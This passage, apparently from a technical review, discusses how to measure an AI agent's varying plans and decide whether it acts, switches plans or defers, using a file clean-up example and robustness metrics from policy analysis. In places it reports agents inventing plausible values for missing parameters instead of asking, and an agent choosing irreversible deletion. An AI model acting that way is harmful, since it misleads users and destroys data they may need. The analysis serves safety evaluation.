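For tasks with several good solutions, Raj and colleagues propose grouping similar runs into clusters, each representing one strategy, and measuring consistency within each cluster. This is a sensible way to measure how reliably an agent carries out a strategy, but it would remove the warning in the shared-drive case. The archiving plans are identical to one another, and so are the deleting plans, so every distance within a cluster is zero. The number of clusters and the differences between them matter more for deciding whether the agent should defer.

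### Weighting actions by consequence

Archiving is closer to deleting (0.25) than to compressing (0.5) by edit distance, even though deleting is the only one of the three actions that may be irreversible. Jensen–Shannon divergence and action-set distance give the same ranking. All three measures depend on how many actions differ, not on what those actions do.

Existing weights do not fix this. *AgentLTL* (2026) compares an agent's tool calls with a reference sequence, adding 0.5 to the difference score when the tool is right but its arguments differ, and 1 when the tool is different, missing or extra. Two plans that archive the same two folders in opposite orders therefore get a score of 1, because two calls have different arguments, and replacing one "archive" call with "delete" also gives a score of 1. Raj and colleagues instead give later steps more weight, because they consider early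 exploration normal but not late disagreement. In the shared drive example, the final report would get the most weight.

Weights should therefore reflect what an action does and how hard it is to undo. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts tool calls into five classes, from R0 for read-only calls to R4 for effects such as sending content to outsiders. A call belongs in R1 only if the earlier state can be restored exactly. This requires that a full record of that state exists, that the agent or its user can restore it without anyone else's help, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. R2 allows a small lasting difference that the user accepts. Unrecognised calls go into R4 by default.

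A simple way to use such classes is to weight each edit by the most serious action involved. Rabanser and colleagues score rule violations as 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity, and the same numbers can serve as an illustration here. Listing, filtering and reporting get 0.25, archiving and compressing get 0.5, and deleting gets 1. The total weight of the edits is then 1 between archive and delete but 0.75 between archive and compress, so the ranking reverses. Pairs with one archiving plan and one deleting plan also account for 73% of the total distance over all 66 pairs, up from 56% without weights.

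Assigning the classes takes judgement. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools with AI assistance, and Sufi then reviewed 150 of them, mostly by approving new suggestions from an AI. Of the 148 tools that received a rating, 75 kept the draft class and 67 moved to a higher one. The right class also depends on circumstances. Deleting files may be reversible if last night's backup worked, but restoring the whole backup could overwrite a colleague's later changes. A weight for reversibility also does not measure regret, which is how much worse a plan does than the best available one. The regret from deleting files depends on whether anyone needs them.

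### Yagubyan's study of tool sequences and arguments

Yagubyan tested whether differences in tool sequences and differences in arguments are equally informative. The study used 19 office tasks, such as emailing a contact or finding a free slot in a calendar, and ten simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input. Six models each ran every task ten times with identical prompts, producing 1,140 traces.

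Tool-sequence similarity is 1 minus the average normalised edit distance between runs. Argument consistency is the average overlap between the arguments of two runs at the same step. If f and f′ are the sets of argument names and values in two calls, then:

overlap = |f ∩ f′| / |f ∪ f′|

For example, suppose two calls both archive the folder "videos", one with a cut-off of one year and the other with a cut-off of two years. They share one of three distinct name–value pairs, so their overlap is 0.33.

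Average tool-sequence similarity was 0.87, compared with 0.69 for argument consistency. Both were lowest on the deliberately vague tasks, such as "Get me ready for the investor call":

| Task category | Tasks | Tool-sequence similarity | Argument consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | 4 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Combining several tools | 4 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Finding information | 4 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
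| Computation | 3 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Ambiguous requests | 4 | 0.79 | 0.52 |

When tool-sequence similarity was at least 0.90, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when it was lower. The shared-drive plans, with a similarity of 0.81, would fall in the lower group. Argument consistency was not significantly linked to correctness, so Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is benign.

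The result for tool sequences is partly an artifact of the scoring. A run counted as correct only if it called every required tool, its key arguments matched expected patterns and its final response covered the request. When some runs omit a required tool, the sequences become less similar and those runs automatically fail. A fairer test would grade only the outcome.

The result for arguments is weaker than the word "benign" suggests. With so few combinations of model and task, a measured correlation of 0.12 is compatible with a true correlation of about 0.3, close to the 0.32 that Yagubyan found for tool sequences. Argument consistency also mixes differences in arguments with differences in tool sequences, because it compares calls by position. One extra call early in a run shifts all the later ones, so calls to different tools are compared with each other. All six models date from 2024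 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

Yagubyan also found that 60% of first divergences occurred in the first two steps and recommends checking only those steps as a low-overhead monitor. But even the hard tasks averaged just three tool calls, so most runs had few later steps in which to diverge. On the shared drive, this monitor would flag the compressing plan at step 2 and miss the split between archiving and deleting at step 3. In Mehta's question-answering study, agreement at the second step predicted failure little better than chance.

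### When argument differences matter

Many differences in arguments are harmless, such as a search for "budget" instead of "budget 2026", or a differently worded email. But a plan can use the right tools in the right order and still email the wrong person or pay the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues checked simulated customer-service runs for rule violations and found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common kind for all the models. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, the agents that acted on the wrong branch or release often made this sort of mistake too, since the target of a command is usually an argument.

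Simple overlap can rank such errors in the wrong order. Suppose an email call has a recipient, a subject and a body. If two runs write the same email but send it to different people, they share two of four distinct name–value pairs, an overlap of 0.5. If they send it to the same person but phrase the subject and body differently, they share one of five, an overlap of 0.2. The runs with different recipients therefore look more consistent.

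A critical argument that differs between runs may also be a sign that the agent is guessing. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of agent failures, cites a study in which models tended to invent plausible values for missing parameters instead of asking for them. Comparing arguments across runs can reveal that the request left a value out, but only if the invented value changes.

The operator can divide each tool's arguments into critical ones and the rest. Critical arguments determine who or what the action affects and how much, such as the recipient, the amount, the folder or the level of access. Two plans should count as distinct if they differ in any critical argument, while differences in free text can count for little or nothing. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), for example, the severity level of sending an email depends on whether the recipient is outside the organisation.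 The tool matters as well. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) classes drafting an email for a person as fully reversible and moving funds as irreversible, so a different amount in a draft is much less urgent than a different amount in a payment.

An evaluator should check each tool's default values before comparing plans. Raj and colleagues show two calls to the same personality-scoring tool, one of which sets an optional "scale" to "medium" while the other leaves it out. The calls are identical if "medium" is the default. Otherwise they differ, and comparing only the tool names would miss the difference.

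In the shared drive example, the folder is a critical argument. Suppose five of the seven archiving plans move old videos and the other two move the finance folder, which holds the 2019 invoices. Counting the two groups as different plans lowers the top share from 0.58 to 0.42 and raises the entropy from 1.28 to 1.78 bits, although the tool sequences are unchanged.

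## Scoring what the differences cost

Deleting the old files on the shared drive does no harm if nobody needs them, but it could be a serious mistake if an auditor asks for the 2019 invoices. Plan distances don't measure this difference because they compare the plans themselves, not their outcomes. To estimate how much harm the wrong plan would do, the operator has to score each plan under several assumptions about the world. Robustness metrics then turn each plan's scores into one number.

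### From a table of scores to one number

McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018) compared eleven of these metrics in *Robustness Metrics* and showed that all follow the same three steps. The analyst begins with a table of each plan's score in each scenario, with plans as rows and scenarios as columns.

In step 1, the analyst either keeps the raw score in each cell or replaces it with regret (how far the plan falls short of the best plan in that scenario) or with a pass or fail. In step 2, they select the scenarios that count, such as all of them or only the worst one. In step 3, they combine the selected values, usually by averaging, unless step 2 left only one.

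| Metric | Step 1: express | Step 2: select | Step 3: combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Raw score | Worst scenario | Nothing to combine |
| Minimax regret | Regret | Scenario with the most regret | Nothing to combine |
| Mean | Raw score | All scenarios | Average |
| Share passed | Pass or fail | All scenarios | Average |

Let U(a, s) be the score of plan a in scenario s, and let n be the number of scenarios. Maximin prefers the plan with the highest worst case:

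worst case(a) = minₛ U(a, s)

Minimax regret first subtracts each score from the best score in the same column, and then prefers the plan whose largest regret is smallest:

regret(a, s) = maxₐ′ U(a′, s) − U(a, s)

maximum regret(a) = maxₛ regret(a, s)

The other two metrics use every scenario. With a pass mark τ, they are:

mean(a) = (1/n) Σₛ U(a, s)

share passed(a) = (number of scenarios where U(a, s) ≥ τ) / n

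*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that people confuse maximin with minimax regret, although the two give the same choice only in special cases. A scenario that is equally bad for every plan lowers every plan's worst case but creates no regret, because no other plan would have done better.

### The shared-drive plans

Suppose the operator considers four scenarios: nobody needs the old files again, a colleague needs some of them later, the files are under a legal hold (a duty to preserve them for a court case or investigation), and the drive is still short of space after the clean-up. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and are illustrative.

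| Plan | Files unneeded | Files needed later | Legal hold | Space still short | Worst case | Mean | Share scoring at least 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | 85 | 80 | 70 | 50 | 50 | 71.25 | 4/4 |
| Delete | 95 | 30 | 0 | 55 | 0 | 45 | 2/4 |
| Compress | 60 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 55 | 3/4 |

The best scores in the four columns are 95, 80, 70 and 55. Subtracting each plan's score from these gives the regrets:

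| Plan | Files unneeded | Files needed later | Legal hold | Space still short | Maximum regret | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 3.75 |
| Delete | 0 | 50 | 70 | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| Compress | 35 | 20 | 10 | 15 | 35 | 20 |

Archiving scores best on all four metrics. Deletion scores slightly higher, by at most 10 points, if nobody needs the files or if space is short. Archiving scores higher than compressing in every scenario, so the operator can rule out compressing without choosing a metric.

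With the twelve runs split seven, four and one, the average maximum regret is:

(7 × 10 + 4 × 70 + 1 × 35) / 12 ≈ 32

This number is useful as a warning level but not as a forecast of the loss, because the plans reach their maximum regret in different scenarios. A plan picked at random from the twelve would have an average regret of about 24 under a legal hold and less in the other three scenarios.

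In a second task with the same split, all twelve plans archive the same files before Monday, but seven start with the videos, four with the photographs and one with the scanned documents. The order hardly matters, so the maximum regrets might be 0, 3 and 5, averaging about 1.4 over the runs. If the operator counts each order as a distinct plan, both tasks have a top share of 0.58 and an entropy of 1.28 bits. The agent's indecision could do damage only in the first task, and only the regret scores reflect that difference.

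### Why metrics disagree

The four metrics can rank options differently. *Robustness & Deep Uncertainty*, a university lecture (Doss-Gollin, 2026), compares three dike heights under low, medium and high sea-level rise. The net benefits in millions of dollars are 9, 2 and −6 for the low dike, 3, 4 and 1 for the medium one, and −2, 3 and 8 for the high one. The medium dike ranks first on maximin, minimax regret and the share of scenarios with a benefit of at least 1, but the high dike has the highest mean. The rankings can differ because the low dike is best if the sea rises little and the high dike is best if it rises a lot. A dike that was best in every scenario would have ranked first on all four metrics.

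McPhail and colleagues measured how often metrics disagree in three case studies. One compared 72 ways of expanding the water supply of southern Adelaide under 125 climate scenarios. Another compared 19 policies for releasing water from Lake Como in Italy under 28 scenarios, judged separately on flooding and irrigation. The last compared 11 long-term flood-protection strategies for the Waas, a hypothetical river based on part of the Rhine delta, under 3,000 scenarios. For each pair of metrics, they counted how often both ranked two options in the same order:

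| Metrics compared | Adelaide, supply | Como, flooding | Como, irrigation | Waas, flood damage | Waas, casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin and minimax regret | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% |
| Maximin and mean | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Mean and minimax regret | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |

Maximin did so badly in Adelaide because many of the options had a reliability of 0% in their worst scenario, so it ranked them as equal. The other metrics still distinguished them. The same would happen on the shared drive if the operator added a scenario in which the disk fails on Sunday night and every plan scores 0. All three worst cases would become 0, but the maximum regrets would still be 10, 70 and 35.

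Changing the metric can also reverse a ranking instead of losing it. If archiving scored 35 instead of 50 when space is short, its worst case would be 35, against 40 for compressing, so maximin would rank compressing first. Minimax regret would still rank archiving first, because its maximum regret would be 20, against 35 for compressing.

The last step had the most influence. Metrics that take a single value, a sum or an average usually agreed with one another, while those that describe the shape of the scores often disagreed with the rest. One metric, based on how sharply peaked the scores are, agreed with maximin on only 8% of the Adelaide pairs. Steady scores are also a poor goal for an agent. Compressing has the steadiest scores of the three shared-drive plans, but archiving scores higher in every case.

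The comparison did not include the share of scenarios passed, which depends heavily on the pass mark. At a pass mark of 50, archiving passes in all four scenarios and compressing passes in three. At 60, both pass in three, although archiving scores at least 10 points higher than compressing in every scenario.

*Guidance framework and software for understanding and achieving system robustness* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2021), a later guide to choosing a metric, starts with whether the problem has a meaningful threshold. A city's water supply has to meet demand, so pass or fail is a natural measure. Without a threshold, raw scores suit a planner who is aiming for high performance, and regret suits one who wants to avoid a decision that will look wrong in hindsight. The worse the consequences of failure, the more weight bad scenarios should get.

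An agent's task often needs more than one of these. A legal hold is a threshold, while the amount of space freed is a matter of degree. The guide also includes a measure that is 0 for a score above the threshold and otherwise equals the shortfall. With a threshold of 50, the largest shortfall is 0 for archiving, 10 for compressing and 50 for deleting, so this measure distinguishes a near miss from a disaster, which a threshold alone does not.

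### Changes of decision and changes of value

Plan instability measures how often the decision changes. Medical decision analysts used a similar measure to test whether a recommended treatment depended on uncertain inputs. Felli and Hazen (1998) objected in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information* that this measure ignores how much the change affects the outcome. The effect is often small, so counting changed decisions can "dramatically" overstate how sensitive a problem is.

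They proposed using the expected value of perfect information instead. This is the average gain from learning the true scenario before choosing:

EVPI = average over s of [maxₐ U(a, s)] − maxₐ [average over s of U(a, s)]

If the four shared-drive scenarios are equally likely, an operator who always knew the true one would average (95 + 80 + 70 + 55) / 4 = 75 points. Archiving every time averages 71.25, so perfect information is worth 3.75 points. *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis* (Felli and Hazen, 1999) expresses the same quantity as the probability that the information changes the decision, multiplied by the average gain when it does. On the shared drive, the best plan changes from archiving to deleting in two of the four scenarios, with an average gain of 7.5 points, and 0.5 × 7.5 is again 3.75. The manager would therefore gain little from the information, even though it would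 change the decision half the time.

The second paper applies this to a published analysis of treatments for a throat cancer. The best option was surgery followed by radiation, which gave 108 quality-adjusted weeks of survival. The original analysts had judged the choice sensitive to five inputs. Felli and Hazen estimated that perfect knowledge of any one of them would add less than 1.2% to the 108 weeks. The most valuable input to know, the chance of disease-free survival after radiation alone, was not among the five.

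EVPI is closely related to regret. In *Decision Flexibility*, Chávez and Shachter (1995) define a plan's "brittleness" as its expected regret and prove that the plan with the best average score is also the least brittle. This is because a plan's average regret equals the average of the best scores in each scenario minus the plan's own average score, and the first term is the same for every plan. For archiving, the average regret is 75 − 71.25 = 3.75, which is also the EVPI. Mean regret therefore ranks plans in the same order as mean score, but its size also shows how much a better choice could save.

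For the unstable agent, a plan picked at random from the twelve runs has a mean regret of about 13.9. Always archiving would reduce that by about 10 points, to 3.75, without any information from the manager. Asking the manager could remove at most the remaining 3.75. Most of this agent's regret therefore comes from sometimes choosing a poor plan rather than from not knowing the true scenario.

The value of a question also depends on which facts it reveals. Under equal weights, asking whether there is a legal hold is worth nothing, because archiving is the best choice whether the answer is yes or no. Asking whether the office can permanently do without the files could be worth the full 3.75, if nobody needs them in the scenario where space is short. If the answer is yes, the agent should delete them, and otherwise it should archive them.

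*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measures the importance of single facts in a similar way on 43 planning tasks, such as vehicle routing and staff scheduling. For each fact hidden from the agent, a solver finds the plan with the best worst-case outcome, given that the fact may or may not hold. The fact's regret is the loss that is still possible under this plan. In a candy-blending task, today's best possible profit is $2,800. It would be $3,250 with the outdated price of glucose syrup, but the best blend would be the same, so not knowing the new price has a regret of 0. A fact can therefore change the outcome a lot without being worth asking about. The price of maltose does change the best blend, and its regret is 0.093 on a scale from 0 to 1.

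Calculating EVPI requires probabilities, which may not be available under deep uncertainty. One way around this is to calculate how confident the manager would have to be that the files do not matter for deleting to be the better choice. Suppose the two scenarios in which the files matter are equally likely, and so are the two in which they do not. Deleting then scores an average of 7.5 points more than archiving if the files do not matter and 60 points less if they do, so it is better only if the chance that the files matter is below about 11%. The manager may know that the chance is higher than that without knowing exactly what it is.

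### Act, switch or defer

An agent could respond to a set of differing plans in three ways, depending on their scores. A plan is acceptable here if it scores at least τ in every scenario and has a maximum regret of at most r. The shared drive example uses τ = 50 and r = 10.

If every proposed plan is acceptable, the agent can act on any of them. This is the case when the plans differ only in which folder they move first.

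If only some plans are acceptable, the agent should switch to the acceptable plan with the smallest maximum regret. On the shared drive, this is archiving. The agent should archive even if only one run in twelve proposed it, because the agent uses repeated planning to find candidate plans and the scores to choose between them.

If no plan is acceptable, the agent should defer. Suppose the archive is full, so the agent can only delete or compress the files. Deletion fails if anyone needs the files or they are under a legal hold, and compression fails if space is short. Neither plan is safe in every scenario, but each scenario has at least one plan that scores 50 or more, so the agent should ask which scenario applies.

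Asking about the scenario does not always help. If the pass mark were 60, no plan would pass when space is short, even with the archive available. The manager would then have to change the request, for instance by extending the deadline or buying more storage.

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinctions on tasks such as choosing an apartment for a group. The model should act if one choice is acceptable under every possible preference, ask if each preference has an acceptable choice but no single choice suits them all, and propose changing the requirements if no choice meets them. On 4,320 tasks, GPT-6-Astra picked the right response 92.6% of the time. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on tasks where it should have acted. The prompt was part of the problem. In a separate test with pairs of similar tasks, spelling out what the response had to contain raised the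 share of pairs that the model got entirely right from 76.7% to 98.3%.

Agents that ask too much would benefit most from the option to switch, but the robust plan has its own drawbacks. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) compared aggressive planners, which commit to assumptions early, with conservative ones in two text-based environments. Accuracy was similar, and the conservative planners generally failed less often, but they needed far more model calls when common sense could have filled the gaps. On the shared drive, archiving also gives up 10 points if the files turn out to be useless.

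The rule needs both the pass mark and the regret limit because regret depends on the alternatives in the table. If all twelve runs delete the files and the operator scores only the proposed plans, deletion is the best plan in every column and its regret is 0. Deletion still fails the pass mark, because it scores 0 under a legal hold. A check for instability alone would miss any error that all the runs share.

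A better solution is to add alternative plans. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) finds the best climate policy for each of 100 model structures and scores all 100 policies under every structure. An agent could do the same on a small scale by planning once under each assumption and scoring each plan under all of them. Planning for a legal hold would probably add archiving to the table even if the plain request always led to deletion.

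### Who supplies the scores

Without a simulation model, the scores have to come from a person or a language model, and the easiest choice is the agent itself.

Suppose the agent wrongly assumes that last night's backup worked. It would then see little harm in deletion and might score it 80 instead of 30 if someone needs the files later, and 60 instead of 0 under a legal hold. The maximum regret of deletion would fall from 70 to 10, the same as for archiving, and the average over the twelve runs would fall from 32 to about 12. The same assumption that produced the plans to delete would also make the scores understate the harm of deleting.

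Some evidence suggests that such errors would carry through to the decision. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) offered models contracts for tasks and asked them to estimate their chance of success. The models quite consistently accepted a contract when their estimate was above some threshold, so a poor estimate would lead to a poor choice even if the model applied the rule carefully. The study did not test whether a model that scores plans repeats the errors of the model that wrote them, which remains an open question for this method.

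Random scoring errors are less of a concern here. Deletion would match archiving on maximum regret only if it scored at least 70 when a colleague needs the files and at least 60 under a legal hold. The operator would have to overrate deletion by 40 points in one cell and 60 in the other. Two independent mistakes of that size are unlikely, but one false belief about the backup could cause both.

A practical compromise is to let a person set the most influential scores. The office's records manager could decide once that permanent deletion under a legal hold always scores 0, and the agent could fill in the harmless cells. A different model could also score the table without seeing the agent's reasoning, although it might share the agent's assumptions. If precise scores seem artificial, the agent could instead use the share of scenarios passed, which requires only a yes or no in each cell. Regret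 requires more, because the scorer has to judge whether a 10-point gap matters as much in one scenario as in another.

### How the choice of scenarios changes the result

Scores also depend on which scenarios the operator includes. *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2020) studied this with the Lake Problem, a standard model of a town that decides how much pollution to release into a lake. The study evaluated 4,611 pollution-control plans on 300 sets of 20 to 100 scenarios. Some sets covered the possible conditions evenly, some clustered around a few very different futures, and others followed a line from the best conditions to the worst.

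Switching from one type of scenario set to another often changed a plan's robustness value by more than 10% but usually had little effect on how the plans ranked. How the scenarios covered the possible conditions mattered more than how many there were. There were exceptions, especially for metrics that describe the shape of the scores, and the specific results are probably particular to the Lake Problem, according to the paper.

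If the pattern holds for agents, choosing the most robust plan is safer than comparing a robustness value with a fixed limit. Suppose an operator has the agent defer whenever the average maximum regret over the twelve runs is above 30. With all four scenarios, the average is 32, so the agent defers. Without the legal hold scenario, the maximum regret of deletion drops from 70 to 50 and the average falls to about 25, so the agent goes ahead. The ranking of the plans stays the same, with archiving still the best.

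Leaving out more scenarios can also reverse the ranking. If the operator also forgets that a colleague might need the files, deletion has zero regret in both remaining scenarios and becomes the best plan. The 2020 paper describes a similar reversal in a study of airport planning, where a fixed plan did better than an adaptive one under a narrow range of future demand and worse under a wide range.

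The choice of scenarios also reintroduces probabilities. In Doss-Gollin's example, a dike passes in 70% of scenarios when sea-level rise varies evenly between 0 and 2 metres, and in 90% when the scenarios concentrate between 0.3 and 0.7 metres. An operator who lists three versions of "nobody needs the files" gives that possibility three times the weight in the mean and in the share of scenarios passed. Repeating a scenario does not affect maximin or minimax regret, but a single extreme scenario can determine both. An operator who wants to apply one limit to many tasks should therefore use the same kinds of scenario each time.

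No metric can account for a scenario that nobody has listed. In Chávez and Shachter's example, the planners of a boat crossing prepare for a broken oar and a thunderstorm, but the boat springs a leak. In the shared-drive example, the whole company might be able to read the archive, and the old files might contain salary details. Archiving would then be a serious mistake, even though it passed every test in the table. Methods such as scenario discovery can search many combinations of conditions, but someone first has to specify which conditions can vary.

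### What researchers have tested

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have calculated these metrics across an agent's varying plans and tested whether they predict when the agent should defer. The three responses and the shared-drive numbers illustrate a proposed way to apply methods from policy analysis to agents, which is not yet an established practice.

*YUKTI* (Mishra, 2026) uses a language model to turn a written description of a situation into a numerical problem, then applies standard solvers to find a compromise plan that performs well under different assumptions. On test problems whose structure differed from what the planner had assumed, the compromise had over 90% less regret on average than a plan based on single fixed values. A reasoning model that received the correct numbers and chose a plan itself had about 47 times the regret of the compromise. This suggests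 calculating the metrics in code once the table is complete, instead of asking the agent which plan seems most robust. However, the study tested only how to choose a plan and did not examine whether to involve a person.

Tang and colleagues study a setup closer to deferral, because their agents can question a person who holds the missing facts. The researchers paired each fact that changes the best plan with a similar-sounding one that does not. Four leading models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that did not, so their questions only slightly favored the useful facts. The researchers used the regret scores to grade the agents' questions, but the agents did not use them to decide when to ask.

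The same benchmark would suit a first direct test. Its solver can score any plan with or without each hidden fact, so a model wouldn't have to judge its own work. The benchmark would also provide many failures to predict, since the models' first plans were impossible to carry out on 58% to 98% of tasks when facts were missing, compared with 5% to 28% when they had all the facts. A researcher could have an agent plan each task several times, calculate the maximum regret of its plans, and check whether the tasks with the most regret are the ones where it should have asked.

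## Finding the conditions that change the plan

Deleting the old files on the shared drive has a maximum regret of 70, but this number does not show which conditions lead the agent to delete them. An operator who knew those conditions could change them or ask about them. With four scenarios, reading the table may be enough to find them. Ten conditions that can each be present or absent produce 1,024 combinations, and finding the pattern then takes a systematic search.

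### Testing a plan until it fails

Policy analysts do this kind of search as part of robust decision making, a RAND procedure. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) presents the procedure as an alternative to relying on predictions. The analysts first agree with the people affected on the goals, the options and the uncertain conditions. They run a candidate plan through a model of many possible futures, then search the results for the conditions that separate failures from successes, a step called vulnerability analysis. They then revise the plan to cope with those conditions and test it again, often with new futures added.

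The US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states used the procedure in a 2012 study of the Colorado River, which supplies nearly 40 million people. They combined projections of river flow with six scenarios for water demand and two for how the system would be operated, then simulated each of the 23,508 resulting futures to 2060. One goal was to keep the surface of Lake Mead above 1,000 feet. Current management was likely to miss that goal when the long-term average flow at Lee Ferry fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. The study then tested packages of conservation, water reuse and desalination against the same futures.

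Scenario discovery is the statistical form of vulnerability analysis. *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant, 2009) describes it as using algorithms to find plausible conditions that could lead to unacceptable outcomes, so that decision makers can hedge against them.

### The patient rule induction method

The usual algorithm is the patient rule induction method, or PRIM. It needs a table with one row per run, a column for each condition, and a final column that marks the runs of interest, such as failures. It returns a "box", which is a range of values for each of a few conditions. Two numbers describe how good a box is:

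density = runs of interest in the box / all runs in the box

box coverage = runs of interest in the box / all runs of interest

Machine-learning researchers call these precision and recall. Box coverage is unrelated to the acted-on share, the other quantity called coverage. Arzamasov and Böhm (2019), in *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction*, set out the algorithm in detail. In outline, it works like this:

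1. Start with a box that contains every run.
2. For each condition, try cutting off a thin slice at the low end and at the high end, for example 10% of the remaining runs. Keep the cut that leaves the highest density.
3. Repeat this "peeling" and record each box. Box coverage can only stay the same or fall as the box shrinks.
4. Stop when the box contains too few runs, and choose one of the recorded boxes.
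5. "Paste" slices back onto the chosen box for as long as its density does not fall.

The analyst looks for a second box by removing the runs in the first one and starting again. The method is called "patient" because it trims only a little at a time, which limits the damage from one poor cut.

EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a software tutorial, repeats an energy-policy analysis that Bryant and Lempert published in 2010. The data contain 882 simulation runs, 89 of them of interest, and nine uncertain inputs. Peeling produced a series of boxes, including these:

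| Box | Conditions | Runs | Runs of interest | Density | Box coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 0 | 882 | 89 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Smallest box | 6 | 45 | 45 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Chosen box | 4 | 87 | 67 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Chosen box without "cellulosic cost" | 3 | 95 | 68 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

The smallest box contains only runs of interest, but it misses half of them and takes six conditions to describe. The final box takes only three: a limited supply of biomass, a high backstop price for biomass, and demand that responds weakly to price.

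The tutorial drops the fourth condition because its effect could be due to chance. If the true density were 0.72, as in the wider box, a group of 87 runs would contain 67 or more runs of interest about 16% of the time. However, when the software repeated the analysis on ten random resamples of the data, the fourth condition reappeared in nine and the other three in all ten.

With the first box removed, the best candidate for a second reached 0.35, short of the required 0.8. This figure must be a density, although the tutorial calls it coverage, because no whole number of the 21 remaining runs of interest would give a coverage of 0.35.

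Decision trees are the main alternative to PRIM. On the same data, a tree produced eight regions, and the best had a density of 0.64 and a box coverage of 0.61, both lower than the values for PRIM's box. Torres Lahoz, Azevedo and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning*, note that trees often do better on these two measures but may need so many regions that the result is hard to use.

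### A log of 200 runs

The same method could be applied to an agent's plans, although this is a proposed transfer and the numbers here are invented. Suppose the operator has the agent plan the shared-drive task 200 times. Half of the runs include a retention policy, which says how long the office must keep its files, and half of the requests mention a deadline. Each combination appears in 50 runs. The operator also varies the order of the file list, the format of the request and some irrelevant text. The agent plans to delete files in 60 runs:

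| | Deadline mentioned | No deadline |
|---|---|---|
| No retention policy in context | 45 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| Retention policy in context | 4 of 50 | 2 of 50 |

Because these conditions are either present or absent, each cut removes half of the remaining runs instead of a thin slice:

| Step | Runs left | Deletions | Density | Box coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 200 | 60 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
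| Remove runs with a retention policy | 100 | 54 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Remove runs without a deadline | 50 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Remove runs that list videos first | 25 | 23 | 0.92 | 0.38 |

Cutting on the deadline first would have given a density of only 0.49, so the algorithm starts with the policy. The last cut is not worth making, because it halves the box coverage and a random half of the 50 runs would have about a 54% chance of a density just as high, by the test from the energy study. The operator therefore stops at the box "no retention policy in context, and a deadline is mentioned", which has a density of 0.90 and a box coverage of 0.75. Pasting changes nothing, because putting back the runs without a deadline would lower the density to 0.54.

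An operator who changed one condition at a time could have missed this pattern. With a policy and no deadline, the agent deletes files in 4% of runs. Removing the policy raises this to 18%, and adding a deadline instead raises it to 8%. Neither result suggests that making both changes would raise it to 90%. Studies that vary one thing at a time have this limitation. Xu and colleagues applied each kind of change to agents' inputs separately, and they list combined changes as future work.

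### From a box to a question

If the agent archives the files in the other 140 runs, the top share is 0.70. With only this score, the agent can stop, but it cannot tell the manager what to clear up. The box lets the agent identify the missing fact. The request already mentions a deadline, so the agent can ask about the policy: "Does a retention policy apply to the old files on the shared drive?"

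If the manager says yes and supplies the policy, the agent can plan again with the policy in its context. In the log, the agent deleted files in only 4 of the 50 runs that had both the policy and a deadline, but those four are a reason to check the new plan before carrying it out. If the manager says that no policy applies, the log is less helpful because it includes runs without a policy in the context but none with a statement that no policy applies. The operator would need new runs to learn how the agent reacts to that statement.

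The deadline should be handled differently, because archiving also frees space before Monday and the deadline is therefore a poor reason to delete anything. If the deadline does lead the agent to delete, the agent probably needs a clearer instruction or fewer permissions, and asking the manager would not help.

The box also describes when the agent deletes files, whether or not deletion is wrong. In the Colorado study, a simulation determined whether the plan failed. An operator with a table of scores could get closer to that test by marking runs whose plan has a high maximum regret, instead of every run that deletes something.

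Jain, Khurana and colleagues (2026), in *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking*, propose a similar way to choose questions. They call a premise "load-bearing" if the action depends on whether it is true. Their system would block a consequential action until every load-bearing premise is settled, unless an expert overrides the block and the system records the risk. It would ask first about premises that would change the action if they were false, and only when the answer is worth the interruption. The person would see the premise, the evidence against it, what would change, and one or two ways forward. Jain and colleagues have not tested the design.

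Running 200 plans for a single clean-up would rarely be worthwhile. The method suits tasks that come up often, because the operator can run the analysis once and have the agent ask about the policy whenever it receives a similar request.

### Adaptive stress testing

In a related search called adaptive stress testing, a second program looks for conditions that make a system fail and uses the results so far to choose what to try next. *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, 2025) applies this to language-model planners, mainly on a simulated motorway where the model chooses whether to change lanes, accelerate, slow down or carry on.

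The search program can make nine changes to the prompt. It can ask for a cautious or an aggressive driving style, remove one of four kinds of sensor data, remove the worked examples, add noise to the measurements, or shuffle the order of the details. At least one kind of sensor data must remain, which leaves 240 settings. Testing every setting in 20 traffic situations, with five answers per situation, takes 24,000 model calls. Chakraborty and colleagues estimated that this would cost about $95 with Claude Sonnet 4 at September 2025 prices.

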